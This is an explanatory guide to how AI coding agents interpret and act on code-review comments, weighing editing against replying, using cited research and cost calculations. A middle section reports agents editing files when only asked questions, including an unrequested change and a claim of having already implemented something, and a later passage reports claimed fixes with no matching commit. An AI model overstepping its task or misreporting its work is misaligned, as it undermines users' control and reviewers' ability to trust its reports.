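Ebert (2018), in *Communicative Intention in Code Review Questions*, classified 499 questions from reviews of Android, Google's operating system for phones. Ebert's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Confusion in Code Reviews* (2019), describes the work in more detail. Raters sorted the questions by what the developer was trying to achieve, whatever the wording. They dropped two sentences that weren't questions and five questions whose meaning they couldn't agree on, which left 492:

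| What the developer was doing | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a change | 163 | "const?" |
| Requesting an action directly | 32 | "can you put each argument on its own line?" |
| Seeking confirmation | 92 | "Is request cloning still necessary?" |
| Seeking information | 58 | "When can this be null?" |
| Seeking the rationale | 45 | "Why is this included?" |
| Seeking clarification | 24 | "What's happening here?" |
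| Seeking an opinion | 21 | "Which name do you suggest?" |
| Expressing criticism, anger or surprise | 38 | "Do you really want to return the address of a local variable here?" |
| Raising a hypothetical case | 13 | "What about if an already Jack server is running?" |
| Asking rhetorically | 6 | "What gives?" |

About 49% of the questions sought information, including confirmation and opinions. Another 40% sought an action (33% through a suggestion and 7% through a direct request), and 8% expressed an attitude.

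The raters often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa, which works like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two labelers, was 0.40. If they used the 12 categories about as often as the final counts suggest, any two of them agreed on only about half of the questions. Some of those disagreements wouldn't matter to an agent, because it should reply in words whether a reviewer wants information or clarification. But the questions that the raters gave up on included "Is this line to be removed?" An agent would have to choose between editing the code and answering, since the question could mean "Remove this line" or "Do you intend to remove it?"

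The 40% also doesn't measure how often a reviewer would welcome an edit in response to a question. Returning the address of a function's local variable is a bug in languages such as C, because the variable ceases to exist when the function ends. The raters classified the question about this as criticism, but the reviewer almost certainly wanted a fix. Questions that seek confirmation can also be conditional requests. The reviewer who asked about request cloning probably wants it removed if it is no longer necessary.

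### Why a second study found more suggestions

Kazemi, Lamothe and McIntosh, in *Interrogative Comments Posed by Review Comment Generators*, applied Ebert's broad categories to reviews of Gerrit, an open-source code review tool. They compared questions from people with questions from software that writes review comments, including three small models trained for the job and two general language models:

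| | People | Trained for review | GPT-4 | LLaMA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | 63% | 40% | 14% | 14% |
| Request for information | 23% | 57% | 73% | 84% |
| Rhetorical question | 9% | 3% | 0% | 2% |
| Hypothetical case | 5% | 0% | 13% | 0% |

People at Gerrit mostly used questions to make suggestions, while people at Android used them more often to get information than to request action. Judging by the percentages, Kazemi and colleagues labeled about 103 questions written by people. With a random sample of that size, the true share of suggestions would probably be between 54% and 72%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

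Kazemi and colleagues kept only comments that opened a thread. Ebert's sample seems to include replies, since "Which name do you suggest?" reads like a code author answering a reviewer. Authors rarely suggest code changes when replying to reviewers, so including replies lowers the share of suggestions. An agent mostly handles opening comments, so the Gerrit figure is more relevant in this respect.

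However, the Gerrit labelers could see how the author had responded, and a reply of "Done" makes an ambiguous question look like a request. Ebert's raters saw the rest of the comment but apparently not the replies. An agent reading a new comment has no replies to look at either.

The categories explain less of the gap. Kazemi and colleagues had no separate class for direct requests and found no questions that expressed an attitude. Even if every attitude question at Android counted as a suggestion, the share of questions seeking action would rise only from 40% to 47%.

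Teams probably differ too. In interviews for *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review* (Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues, 2018), employees of a company that assesses software quality said they rarely wrote questions to check their understanding of a change. One explained that colleagues in the same office ask the author in person. Requests would therefore make up more of such a team's written questions than those of a project whose members live on different continents.

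No fixed rule works for both projects. An agent that treated every question as a request would misread most questions at Android and more than a third at Gerrit. If it treated none as requests, it would misread 40% at Android and 63% at Gerrit. A team can see which project it resembles by labeling a hundred of its own past questions as requests or genuine questions. A sample that size is enough to distinguish 40% from 63%, but not 63% from 71%, a difference that also matters.

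The figures for GPT-4 and LLaMA2 suggest that an agent should edit less often when an AI reviewer asks a question. These models saw only a fragment of the change, so they asked about things they could have looked up in the repository. In one Gerrit review, a person proposed a shorter way to sort a list, while one of the trained models wrote that the code was "a bit confusing" and asked whether it worked for a single item. Newer AI reviewers can search the code and may ask fewer such questions. When they do ask, the agent's answer mainly helps people who read the thread, because an AI reviewer may never read it.

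### Cues that a reviewer wants a change

The form of a question is an unreliable cue to its purpose. One-word questions such as "const?", "Remove?" and "Multicatch?" were suggestions at Android, and questions starting with "when" or "where" usually sought information. Questions starting with "why" can do either. "Why is this included?" asks for a reason, but "Why not create a static library?" is a suggestion. Ebert's raters also put two similar negative questions in different categories, labeling "Don't we need to increment 'i' in the else case here" a suggestion and "shouldn't this just be a failure?" a request for confirmation.

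A question that names an alternative is stronger evidence that the reviewer wants a change. The reviewer who asked "How about assigning is_success directly?" had already worked out what the code should be, which someone who only wanted an explanation would have no reason to do. Such questions aren't always requests, though. When one reviewer asked whether a path shouldn't be something else "instead," the raters decided that the reviewer was mainly expressing surprise at what the text said.

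Reviewers who request an action directly tend to address the author, as in "Can you make these different?" But so does "Can you clarify what you mean?", so the agent should look at the verb. "Move," "rename" and "put" call for an edit, while "explain" and "clarify" call for a reply. The sentence after the question can also show which one the reviewer wants. One reviewer asked why blank lines showed up as code changes, then added "Pls avoid this."

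Later replies, when there are any, are the best evidence of what a reviewer's question meant. Pascarella and colleagues took 900 threads from OpenStack, Android and Qt that began with a question and sorted them by what the reviewer needed to know. Two of the researchers classified the threads separately and disagreed on only six. They had the advantage of reading each whole thread, including the answers, and they had worked out the categories together beforehand.

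Reviewers' most common need by far was to know whether an alternative solution would work. The second was to check that they had understood the code, and the third was to learn the reason for the change. Code authors often switched to the alternative without replying, which suggests that they read many questions about alternatives as requests.

Other threads show why an agent shouldn't always do the same. One reviewer wrote, "This looks like an unrelated change. Should it be in a separate commit?" The author explained that the new code needed it, and the reviewer accepted this. An agent that split the commit would have followed the reviewer's wording but broken the change. Another reviewer asked, "Is this needed?" The author admitted that it was required only in certain cases but said they generally added it anyway, which gave the reviewer a choice that the question alone hadn't.

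Answering a question can also lead the reviewer to make a clearer request. In a third thread, the reviewer asked when a condition would be false but not undefined. The author pointed to the line that explained it, and the reviewer then suggested documenting those situations in a code comment. If an agent had guessed at an edit instead of answering, it would probably have changed the condition.

### "Why delete this?"

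Most of the cues favor answering the checkout question rather than changing the code. The reviewer asks for a reason, names no replacement and doesn't tell the author to do anything. The only point against this is that the obvious alternative to deleting a line is to put it back, so the reviewer doesn't need to name it.

Guo and colleagues' system would treat the question "Why delete this?" as an order to restore the line. But they built it on comments that had led to edits, which leaves out cases where a reviewer asked about a deletion and was satisfied with the reason. Its 99% accuracy on reversions is therefore weak evidence of how often the question is a request to restore the line in ordinary review.

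An agent that silently restores the deleted code also fails a reviewer who really was confused. In *Confusion in Code Reviews*, Ebert, Castor and colleagues surveyed 54 developers and examined 307 Android comments that expressed confusion. The most common cause was a missing rationale, and another was uncertainty about what a commenter meant. About 41% of respondents said they felt confused at least half the time when reviewing. Confusion delayed merges, and several people admitted it led them to approve changes they didn't understand. Developers most often dealt with confusion by asking for information, and "Why delete this?" may be such a request.

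Many such questions come early in a review. In *Code Review as Decision-Making* (Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2025), ten developers thought aloud during 34 reviews. They established the context and the reason for a change before assessing the code. An agent can prevent some questions by writing the reason for a deletion in the pull request's description before the review starts.

### When an edit costs less than a reply

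The agent can compare the time people lose when it makes an unwanted edit with the time they lose when it only replies to a reviewer who wanted a change. As an illustration, suppose an unwanted edit takes up 20 minutes of people's time, because the reviewer has to read it, object to it and check that it is gone. If the agent only replies and the reviewer wanted a change, suppose the extra round takes eight minutes. Let q be the probability that the reviewer wants a change.

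1. If the agent edits, the average cost is 20(1 − q).
2. If the agent replies, the average cost is 8q.
3. Editing is cheaper when 20(1 − q) < 8q.
4. Rearranging gives q > 20/28, or about 0.71.

The calculation differs slightly from the one for the ask-or-act threshold. Asking the reviewer what a comment means always takes the reviewer's time, while answering the reviewer's question takes extra time only if the reviewer wanted something else.

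If the agent knows only that a comment is a question, it should reply in both projects. At Android, where 40% of questions are requests for a change, editing loses 12 minutes on average and replying loses about three. At Gerrit, where 63% are, editing loses about 7.4 minutes and replying loses five. The gap at Gerrit is small enough that editing would be better for a team whose reviewers use questions as requests slightly more often.

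The threshold also assumes that the agent makes the right edit whenever the reviewer wants one. If it made the wrong edit one time in ten, and each wrong edit also wasted 20 minutes, the threshold would rise to 0.77.

Small edits change the calculation much more. The keyword `const` tells the compiler that a value must not change, and adding or removing it usually takes seconds. If an unwanted `const` wastes three minutes and an extra round still takes eight, the agent should edit whenever q is above 0.27. It should therefore act on "const?" without discussion, as long as the code still compiles.

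For a larger edit, a named alternative can be enough to justify making it without asking. Suppose reviewers name an alternative in 60% of the questions they mean as requests for a change and in 10% of the rest. Out of 100 questions at Android, 40 would be requests for a change. Of those, 24 would name an alternative, as would six of the other 60. So 24 of the 30 questions that name an alternative, or 80%, would be requests for a change, which is above the threshold. At Gerrit, the share would be 91%.

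By this calculation, naming an alternative justifies an edit at Android only if reviewers do it at least 3.75 times as often in questions that seek a change as in other questions. At Gerrit, 1.5 times is enough. Nobody seems to have measured this ratio, but a researcher could do so with the labeled questions that Ebert published.

The table shows what three rules would cost over 100 questions, using the same assumed figures:

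| Rule | Cost at Android's 40% | Cost at Gerrit's 63% |
|---|---|---|
| Always edit | 1,200 minutes | 740 minutes |
| Always reply first | 320 minutes | 504 minutes |
| Edit if the reviewer names an alternative, otherwise reply | 248 minutes | 276 minutes |

### Answer first, then offer the change

A sensible default is to answer the question truthfully and offer the change in the same message. In the checkout example, the agent could write, "That line rounded each price before the discount, which could lose a cent. The new function rounds the total instead. I can restore the line if something else relies on it." This gives the reviewer the reason and lets them reply briefly if they wanted the line back.

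To answer truthfully when a reviewer asks why a line was removed, the agent has to find the reason, which can change its decision. If it deleted the line by accident while tidying the function, the reviewer almost certainly wants the line back, whatever they meant by the question, so the agent should restore it and say that the deletion was a mistake. The agent should also investigate when the reviewer asks "Is this needed?" If a search shows that nothing uses the code, the reviewer probably wants it removed. If three other files depend on it, the agent should name them and leave the code alone.

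If the user deleted the line without explanation, the agent should ask them why. A guess that sounds like a reason is worse than no answer, because the reviewer may approve the change based on it.

The main objection to this default is that it wastes a round on requests that are obvious to any developer. Ebert notes that reviewers phrase suggestions as questions to be polite, and people don't expect "Could you rename this?" to be answered with "Yes, I could." In the threads that Pascarella and colleagues read, code authors often just made the change. On the assumed figures, replying first to every question at Gerrit would be nearly twice as wasteful as editing whenever the reviewer names an alternative.

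The objection is a good reason to limit the default to doubtful questions. An agent should carry out direct requests and tiny edits at once. When the reviewer names a change, the agent should usually make it, subject to the standard checks on defects and design, and can add a sentence of explanation in case the reviewer wanted one.

For the remaining questions, the agent can shorten the extra round. If it attaches the change to its reply as a patch, a reviewer who wanted the change may need only two minutes to accept it instead of eight. The threshold for editing without asking then rises to 20/22, or 0.91. This works best with a few lines of code, since a long patch adds reading for a reviewer who only wanted an answer.

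Speed is another reason to reply first. At the three projects that Pascarella and colleagues studied, reviewers typically waited several hours for an author's first response, and a quarter of the questions about alternatives went more than a day without one. An agent can answer within minutes, while the reviewer still remembers the code.

### Agents that treat questions as orders

Some agents edit files when the user has only asked a question. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions and cut each off partway through. A language model then played the user for up to three exchanges, asking only "how" and "why" questions such as "why is this slow?" The same model judged whether the agent had edited, created or deleted any files while answering. Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4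 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in six.

In one session, the user asked how feasible something was, and DeepSeek replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." In another, Kimi reasoned that the message was a question but "might be inviting a solution," and eventually edited the file, which was harder to undo than answering the question.

Some of these edits may not have been misreadings. In the session the judge scored as Kimi's most overeager, the user began by asking why a program hid a failure and whether the code wouldn't "spawn a duplicate task." Kimi agreed with both points and edited three files, making one change that nobody had mentioned. Many developers who ask that second question do want somebody to fix the problem, but they don't want the extra change.

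The count also depends on what qualifies as an edit. A person who checked ten of the sessions disagreed with the judge about three, in which the agent had changed only code comments or documents. Lim and Neo kept the stricter definition, which counts those changes as edits. That is the better choice for a pull request, where a reviewer has to read every changed line, but it means the agent changed how a program behaves in fewer sessions than were counted. The users were also talking to their own agent. A question from a reviewer, who may have no authority over the work, is a weaker reason to edit.

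Users have described the same behavior outside experiments, in forum posts such as *One aspect of Cursor is absolutely broken* and *How to stop Gemini 3 Pro from aggressively rewriting code without permission?*. The posts show that it annoys people, but not how common it is.

Published instructions for agents support both answering a question first and treating it as a request for an edit. A prompt in the code repository of Dart, a programming language developed by Google, tells the agent to "explain first, don't just do it" if someone asks how to do something. It also tells the agent to carry out reasonable follow-up actions that a request directly implies, and a polite question can imply one. Milco, in *Proceed Without Asking*, quotes a passage that Claude Code presented as part of its own system prompt, the standing instructions it receives from Anthropic. The passage tells Claude to proceed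 without asking on reversible actions that follow from the original request, and almost any edit to an unmerged branch is reversible. An agent's account of its own prompt may be inaccurate, but if this one is right, the instruction would encourage Claude to edit first when a question could be a request.

A firmer safeguard is to stop the agent from editing until it has answered the question. Anthropic's *best practices* for Claude Code describes a plan mode in which Claude reads files and answers questions without making changes. A team could use such a mode for doubtful review questions and allow edits only after the reviewer accepts the agent's offer to make them.

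Cursor, an AI code editor, has an Ask mode for answering questions without editing files, but a reply in the forum thread *Cursor CLI in ask mode made changes* acknowledges a known issue in which some models apply edits anyway. The suggested workaround is to write "How would you add a copyright notice?" instead of "Add a copyright notice", which relies on the model to distinguish a question from an order. Giving the agent read-only access to the files while it answers prevents edits without relying on the model's judgment.

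## Comments that teach, inform or can wait

Some review comments call for neither an edit nor an answer. The reviewer may want the author to know that a helper exists or that a problem can wait for a later change. In the checkout example, "For next time, we have a helper for this" does both.

### How much reviewers teach

Developers expect to learn from review. When Bacchelli and Bird interviewed 17 developers, 16 brought up knowledge transfer without being asked about it. In a follow-up survey of 873 programmers, 8% ranked it as their first reason for reviewing, and another 30% ranked it second or third.

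Yet only 12 of the 570 comments in the Microsoft sample were specifically about knowledge transfer, and in those the reviewer pointed the author to something to read, such as internal documentation. This count leaves out most teaching, because a reviewer who asks for a different function and explains why is also passing on knowledge. Zhong and colleagues used a broader definition that includes explaining conventions and good practice, and found that 4% to 6% of human reviewers' opening comments fit it. They gave each comment only one label, so they too would have missed many comments that both request a change and teach something.

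Reviewers often leave out the reason for a request. For Widyasari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explanations*, two people labeled 793 comments from Google's open-source projects:

| What the comment contained | Share |
|---|---|
| A suggestion with no reason | 42% |
| A suggestion and a reason | 38% |
| A reason with no suggestion | 10% |
| Neither | 10% |

The sample included only comments that a filter had classified as useful, and the filter favors comments followed by an edit. The sample therefore provides little evidence about comments like the one on the helper.

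The reason a reviewer gives often shows how widely a lesson applies. One reviewer asked the author to use a newer data type and added that the libchrome library was migrating to it. That reason applies beyond the one line to any code the author later writes with the library. When another reviewer wrote only "Let's remove this," the author had to ask why, and made the change after the reviewer pointed to a similar example. An agent would probably have deleted the code without asking, and nobody would have learned the reason.

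### Two ways to misread the helper comment

Suppose the helper is a function called `parse_date`, which reads dates in the shop's local time. The lines in the pull request use universal time instead.

An agent that ignores "for next time" and swaps in `parse_date` now may make discount codes expire several hours early or late.

The agent can also respect those words and still fail to retain what the comment taught. It leaves the code alone, notes that no change is needed and ends the session. Two weeks later the user asks for gift cards, and the agent writes another date parser because it has no record of the comment. The reviewer has to explain the helper again, and it looks as if the agent ignored the first explanation.

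If the reviewer had written only "We have a helper for this," the agent would have more reason to edit, since the comment mentions an alternative and doesn't postpone the change. But the agent could still fix these lines and forget the lesson behind the change.

For the original comment, the agent should leave the code as it is, find the helper and check what it does. It can then tell the user: "The reviewer says we already have `parse_date` for this. It uses local time, so it may not suit expiry dates. I haven't changed these lines. Should I use `parse_date` for other dates from now on?"

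Comments that postpone a fix also need a record. An example comment in Conventional Comments, a published format for labeling review comments, says some buttons should be red "but let's handle this in a follow-up." The agent shouldn't recolor the buttons now, but it can draft a ticket for the user so the follow-up happens.

### What priority labels permit

Reviewers can prevent some of these mistakes by labeling their comments. Google suggests three labels: "Nit" for a minor point, "Optional" or "Consider" for an idea that isn't strictly required, and "FYI" for something the author needn't do in this change. Conventional Comments has nine main labels, and reviewers can add notes to them in parentheses, such as "(blocking)" or "(non-blocking)". Software can read the labels because they follow a fixed format.

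The table gives the meaning of the labels under these two schemes and a reasonable response for an agent.

| Label | Meaning | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Nit, nitpick | A minor or trivial request | Make the edit if it is small and breaks no project rule |
| Optional, Consider | Possibly a good idea, but not required | Make a small edit; leave a larger one to the user |
| FYI, note, thought | Information or an idea that doesn't block the merge | Leave the code alone and tell the user |
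| todo | A small but necessary change | Make the edit |
| chore | A routine task to finish before the merge | Follow the project's instructions, but ask before anything hard to reverse |
| suggestion | A proposed improvement, blocking or not | Judge it by its content, as with an unlabeled comment |
| issue | A specific problem, blocking or not | Check that the problem exists before fixing it |
| question | A possible concern | Investigate and answer |
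| praise | Something the reviewer liked | Leave the code alone |
| (if-minor) | Resolve only if the change turns out to be minor | Try the edit and drop it if it grows |

The label "Nit" can introduce either a small request or a lesson that requires no edit. In its guide on writing comments, Google says that the author should technically make a change marked "Nit". In another guide, copied in Slab's *google code review*, Google tells reviewers to put "Nit" or a similar marker on comments that are purely educational. "Nit: missing space" is plainly a request, but "Nit: newer versions of the language can do this in one line" could be either. If the edit is tiny, the agent can make it and pass on the lesson.

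A priority label doesn't show what the reviewer wants done. In *Simple Conventional Comments* (The Missing Cow, 2024), a developer describes how one team replaced the usual labels for this reason with ones such as "fix," "plan" and "consider," which name the action the author should take. These would be easier for an agent to follow.

Labels also don't show whether the reviewer is right or has the authority to direct the change. If a reviewer labels a comment "nit" but describes a fault that charges shoppers twice, the agent should still test for the fault and tell the user.

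### When there is no label

Most of the comments in this reference have no label. Conventional Comments leaves the default to each organization, since some treat unlabeled comments as blocking and others don't. Google's internal review tool has a built-in default. Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs explain in *Critique* that a comment starts out unresolved and the code's author must address it, but a reviewer can post an optional or informational comment as already resolved.

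An agent should first look for the team's default in the contribution guide. If the guide doesn't give one, phrases such as "for next time" or "in a follow-up" can serve as labels. If the comment has no such phrase, the agent can assume that the reviewer expects a response before the merge, but not necessarily an edit. Treating "This always confused me too" as blocking might lead to an unnecessary sentence of explanation, but that is much less work than rewriting the function because the agent mistook the comment for an order.

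### Saving a lesson as a standing rule

An agent needs a lesson in writing to use it in a later session. Many coding agents read an instruction file at the start of each session, and a team can add lessons from review to that file.

*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes a team that spent four weeks turning review comments into rules for its coding agent. The engineer who received a comment decided whether to make it a rule, based on whether the mistake would plausibly recur in a different context. Each rule had a scope and a reason, and the team could trace it to the event that prompted it. The agent went through a checklist based on the rules before submitting code.

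The file grew from five behavioral rules to 18. Seven of the 18 came from human reviewers, four from review bots, four from proactive analysis and three from failures in live software. Aggarwal and Ghalaty tracked nine kinds of mistake after the team wrote rules against them and saw none recur in 74 "session-exposures."

That number makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The study covers one team and only 11 sessions. The 74 exposures appear to count every session that followed each rule, whether or not the agent had a chance to make the mistake. Only four of the 11 sessions were mainly for writing code, while others were for reviewing pull requests or investigating incidents. The study also didn't compare the agent with one that lacked the rules, so some of the mistakes might not have recurred anyway. It shows that a team can keep such a file and that the agent may benefit, but it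 doesn't show how much.

Rules can also conflict. One required the agent always to close a certain type of resource after use, while another prohibited closing network clients that the framework managed. The team narrowed the first rule after someone noticed the contradiction in a code review. The conflict was easy to settle because the framework's behavior is a matter of fact. If two style rules conflicted, both might be reasonable, and the team would have to choose.

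Whether a rule is worth saving depends on how often the lesson will come up and how likely the rule is to be wrong. Suppose that writing and approving a shared rule takes ten minutes, each repeated comment it prevents would have taken five, and a wrong rule wastes an hour before someone removes it. Let w be the probability that the rule is wrong and n the number of times the lesson will come up again. Saving the rule is worthwhile when 5n(1 − w) > 10 + 60w. The lesson has to come up at least four more times if w = 0.1, and more than eight more times if w = 0.3.

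A rule in the user's own file needs less evidence, because it affects fewer people and the user can delete it. If approval takes one minute and a wrong rule wastes ten, two repeats are enough even at w = 0.3. Aggarwal and Ghalaty's team kept personal and shared rules separately, and an agent can use the same division to decide who should approve a lesson:

- The agent can apply a lesson for the rest of the current task without approval, as long as it stays within the user's instructions.
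- The user approves a rule for the user's own file.
- The team approves a shared rule through a pull request, ideally with the original reviewer checking the wording.

The agent should never write to the shared file on its own. If it did, a stranger could leave a comment on a public repository that changes what the agent does in every later session.

### How a preference becomes policy

Suppose a reviewer writes, "I'd return early here instead of nesting the ifs." The agent makes the edit, saves the rule "Always return early instead of nesting ifs," and applies it in everyone's pull requests. A few months later, a new developer sees early returns throughout the recent code and takes them for the project's style. If the agent searches for a precedent, it finds its own edits. One person's taste has become team policy without anyone having a chance to object.

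This could happen fairly easily, because reviewers offer preferences about as often as rules. In a sample of 298 comments that gave reasons, Widyasari and colleagues found that about 10% cited a rule or principle and 9% expressed a personal preference or opinion. When a reviewer gives no reason for a suggestion, the agent can't tell from the comment alone whether it reflects a rule or a preference.

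Bad rules are also likely to last. Aggarwal and Ghalaty's team refined its rules but rarely removed any, and they acknowledge that an incorrect rule would amplify errors. A team can reduce this risk by giving each shared rule a review date and deleting it if nobody will defend it.

A rule should go no further than the reviewer's comment. "In the checkout, one reviewer prefers early returns" is accurate and belongs in a personal file, if anywhere. If a second reviewer independently asks for the same thing, or the style guide already requires it, the agent has grounds to propose a shared rule. For the helper, once the reviewer has confirmed the exception, the agent could propose "Use `parse_date` for dates that shoppers type in, but not for expiry times."

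### What the user may never learn

A rule file teaches the agent, but the user may learn nothing from it. Aggarwal and Ghalaty see a benefit in new team members inheriting all the rules at once, without the learning curve that produced them. The new members' agents will follow the rules, but a developer who has never had to think about why a network client should stay open may not notice when that rule doesn't apply.

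Reviewers already seem to teach less when they think an AI wrote the code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests they believed were largely AI-written. Of the 195 who gave a substantive answer about how their communication changed, 54 described shifting from mentoring to a more transactional style. One wrote that they explain things to people "so the author learns" but can be blunt with AI.

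Many reviewers mentor contributors in return for effort. In answers about pull requests that took a person little work, 73 of 128 respondents said they put more into a review when they could see that the contributor had made an effort. If an agent handles every comment and the user never appears in the discussion, reviewers have less reason to explain anything. The user then misses lessons that reviewers would have given, as well as those the agent failed to pass on.

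The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, and the survey drew their attention to low-effort AI contributions, which may have prompted complaints. A quarter of the answers about communication described little change, or even an improvement, when a trusted person took responsibility for the AI's work.

Evidence about learning itself is thinner. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 322 developers at a large software company. Half agreed that code review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches, and 28% disagreed. The survey measured developers' beliefs, not their knowledge, and some may find review less valuable because they now learn from AI tools instead.

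Researchers disagree about whether AI can replace this part of review. Kamalı and colleagues warn that moving discussion to an AI threatens the informal guidance that senior developers give in review threads. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from practitioners' online posts, concludes that automated review undermines knowledge transfer and shared ownership. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues instead that an agent can explain a change on demand, in more depth than a senior engineer's rushed comment. It concedes that teams may lose the informal conversations that spread unwritten knowledge.

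An agent can probably explain general programming practice better than a hurried colleague. But it can't explain a fact that only the reviewer knows, and a user who never hears of a comment won't think to ask about it. The agent can reduce both problems by showing the user what the reviewer wrote.

### Why pass on trivial comments

A comment that asks for a small edit may still give a reason worth knowing. Suppose a reviewer writes, "Rename `amt` to `amount`. The payment company uses `amt` for cents, and this is dollars." The agent can safely make the rename in seconds. But the user may write the next piece of payment code by hand, and confusing the two units there would charge shoppers 100 times too much or too little.

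The user is also responsible for the pull request. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 56 of the 195 substantive answers about communication stressed human ownership, including whether the person submitting the code understands it and will maintain it. A user who hasn't seen the reviewer's comments can't easily give that assurance.

People delegate review comments to avoid reading them, and a user who receives a message about every missing space will soon ignore all the messages. The agent should therefore send one summary per round of review. It can put comments that apply beyond the current change at the top and reduce the spelling and spacing fixes to a single line. If the reviewer has corrected the same thing three times, that also belongs at the top, because the user can learn from the repetition even if no single comment taught anything.

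The summary should quote the reviewer's reason instead of paraphrasing it. If the reviewer gave no reason, the agent can offer one but should label it as a guess. Widyasari and colleagues found that ChatGPT could restate reviewers' explanations in a different form with few errors, but it had the original comment to work from. Supplying a reason the reviewer never gave is harder, and the user might repeat a wrong one to the team.

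Some users will want to make certain edits themselves. According to Google, pointing out a problem and letting the developer decide what to do often helps the developer learn, and a secondary goal of review is for developers to need less of it over time. A new employee could ask the agent to handle comments about spelling and formatting but leave those about the team's conventions to them. This is slower than letting the agent do everything, so it makes most sense for conventions the employee will need often.

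## Replying, closing threads and correcting the thresholds

An agent that edits code without asking will sometimes misread a review comment, and the reviewer is most likely to notice. How soon the reviewer notices depends largely on what the agent leaves in the pull request.

### A good reply and a bad one

Suppose the agent has responded to "This crashes when the cart is empty" by making the discount function return zero for an empty cart. A bad reply would be:

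> Great catch! I've fixed this and made the discount logic more robust.

The reviewer can't tell from this which of the two possible fixes the agent chose, whether "more robust" means further edits, or whether anyone ran the code. A better reply would be:

> I took this to mean applying a code to an empty cart shouldn't cause an error. The function now returns zero for an empty cart (commit 4f2a9c1). I assumed empty carts are allowed to reach this function. If the checkout should refuse them earlier, you can revert that commit without losing anything else. The new test failed before the change and passes now (test run 2187). An AI agent wrote this reply for Dana.

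The agent first states how it interpreted the comment, so a reviewer who meant something else can object without opening the code. The assumption about empty carts is the part most likely to be wrong, and the reviewer might never infer it from the edit. A link to the test run lets the reviewer check which version of the code the agent tested.

The offer to revert works only if the fix has its own commit. GitLab's *Code Review Guidelines* tell authors to push changes based on feedback as isolated commits, because combining them makes it harder for reviewers to see what changed. LLVM, a large compiler project, asks contributors to add new commits instead of overwriting the branch, which helps GitHub keep earlier comments attached to the right code. GitHub's *Resolving reviews*, however, recommends batching accepted suggestions into one commit. Batching is fine for spelling corrections that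 the reviewer wrote out, but any edit that required interpretation should have its own commit.

The agent should report what it has done, not what it plans to do. Zhong and colleagues describe a conversation in which a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes to a separate pull request. The agent offered to create one, then said it couldn't. After 16 turns, the reviewer wished it had said so "before you offer to do something that you cannot do."

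The label matters most when the agent posts from the user's account, because nothing else shows who wrote the reply. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), software can now identify Copilot's reviews and comments through explicit attribution fields. Agents without such fields have to put the label in the text of the reply.

### How long conversations last and what happens to the code

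Zhong and colleagues counted an average of 1.76 comments per conversation when people reviewed human-written code. The average was 11.8% higher for agent-written code, at about 1.97, or roughly one extra comment in every five conversations. Conversations that an AI reviewer started were 30.6% shorter than the human baseline, mostly because at least 85% of them ended with the AI's first comment.

Human review of human-written code led directly to a related code change in 47.6% of conversations, compared with 17.5% for agent-written code. The lower figure is weak evidence that agents ignore feedback, because two-thirds of the conversations about their code continued after the review with a reply from the agent. Of the third that ended with the review, about half led to a change, much as with human-written code. More worryingly, as the longer conversations went on, each further human comment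 was less likely to lead to a change and more likely to lead to more discussion.

Zhong and colleagues also tracked the replacement code that reviewers suggested. They counted a suggestion as adopted if the pull request merged and the final code was closer to the suggestion than to the original code. Complexity here means the number of separate paths through the code.

| | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
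|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Average change in lines of code per adopted suggestion | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| Average change in total complexity per adopted suggestion | −0.06 | +0.04 |

The growth is small, at about 240 lines per 1,000 adopted AI suggestions, and it doesn't show that the code got worse. Repairing a defect often means adding a check, and about 38% of the AI suggestions concerned defects, compared with 2% of the human ones. The gap in adoption matters more to an agent, because one that applied AI reviewers' suggestions as readily as people's would make many edits that developers turn down. In a sample of 383 AI suggestions that developers had not adopted, 28.7% were incorrect.

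In another 11.2% of that sample, someone claimed to have fixed the problem, but the researchers found no matching commit. A reply that names the commit lets the reviewer check the claim in seconds.

### Who should mark the thread resolved

Developers disagree about what resolving a thread means. GitLab's *Improve 'Resolve Thread' Lifecycle for MR Comments*, a proposal in the company's issue tracker, describes three incompatible conventions. Some authors resolve threads to tick items off their own to-do list, some do it to tell the reviewer that a fix is ready, and some developers believe that only the reviewer should resolve a thread, after checking the fix. If an agent follows the first convention and the reviewer expects the third, the reviewer may assume that somebody has already checked the fix.

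Official advice varies too. GitHub tells authors to mark conversations as resolved while they work through the feedback. GitLab's current guidelines tell people to resolve only threads they have fully addressed, while an older copy of the *Code Review Guidelines* tells authors to let the reviewer resolve threads.

Closing a thread can affect whether the code merges. Repositories can block a merge until every conversation is resolved, according to GitHub's *New tools to discover and resolve pull request conversations now generally available* (2021). An agent that closes its own threads in such a repository removes a barrier the team deliberately added. The risk is greater if an administrator has also authorized the automated reviewer to approve changes, an option that is off by default according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

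*Let Reviewers Resolve Threads*, a developer's personal rule, is a good default for agents. Under this rule, a code author closes only unambiguous mechanical threads and leaves the rest to the reviewer. If the team allows it, the agent could close the typo thread after applying the reviewer's exact replacement. It should leave the crash thread open, even with a passing test, because the reviewer may have wanted the other fix.

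This rule can stall a pull request. GitHub's *Update conversation resolution permissions* (2018) limits the resolve button to the pull request's author and people with write access, so an outside reviewer may be unable to close a thread they started. The agent can then ask the reviewer to confirm the fix in a reply and let the user close the thread. The GitLab proposal would add a "Suggest resolved" state, in which the author names the commit containing the fix and the reviewer accepts or dismisses it. An agent can already do this by naming the commit in its reply and asking the reviewer to confirm the fix.

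### Edited, closed and repaired

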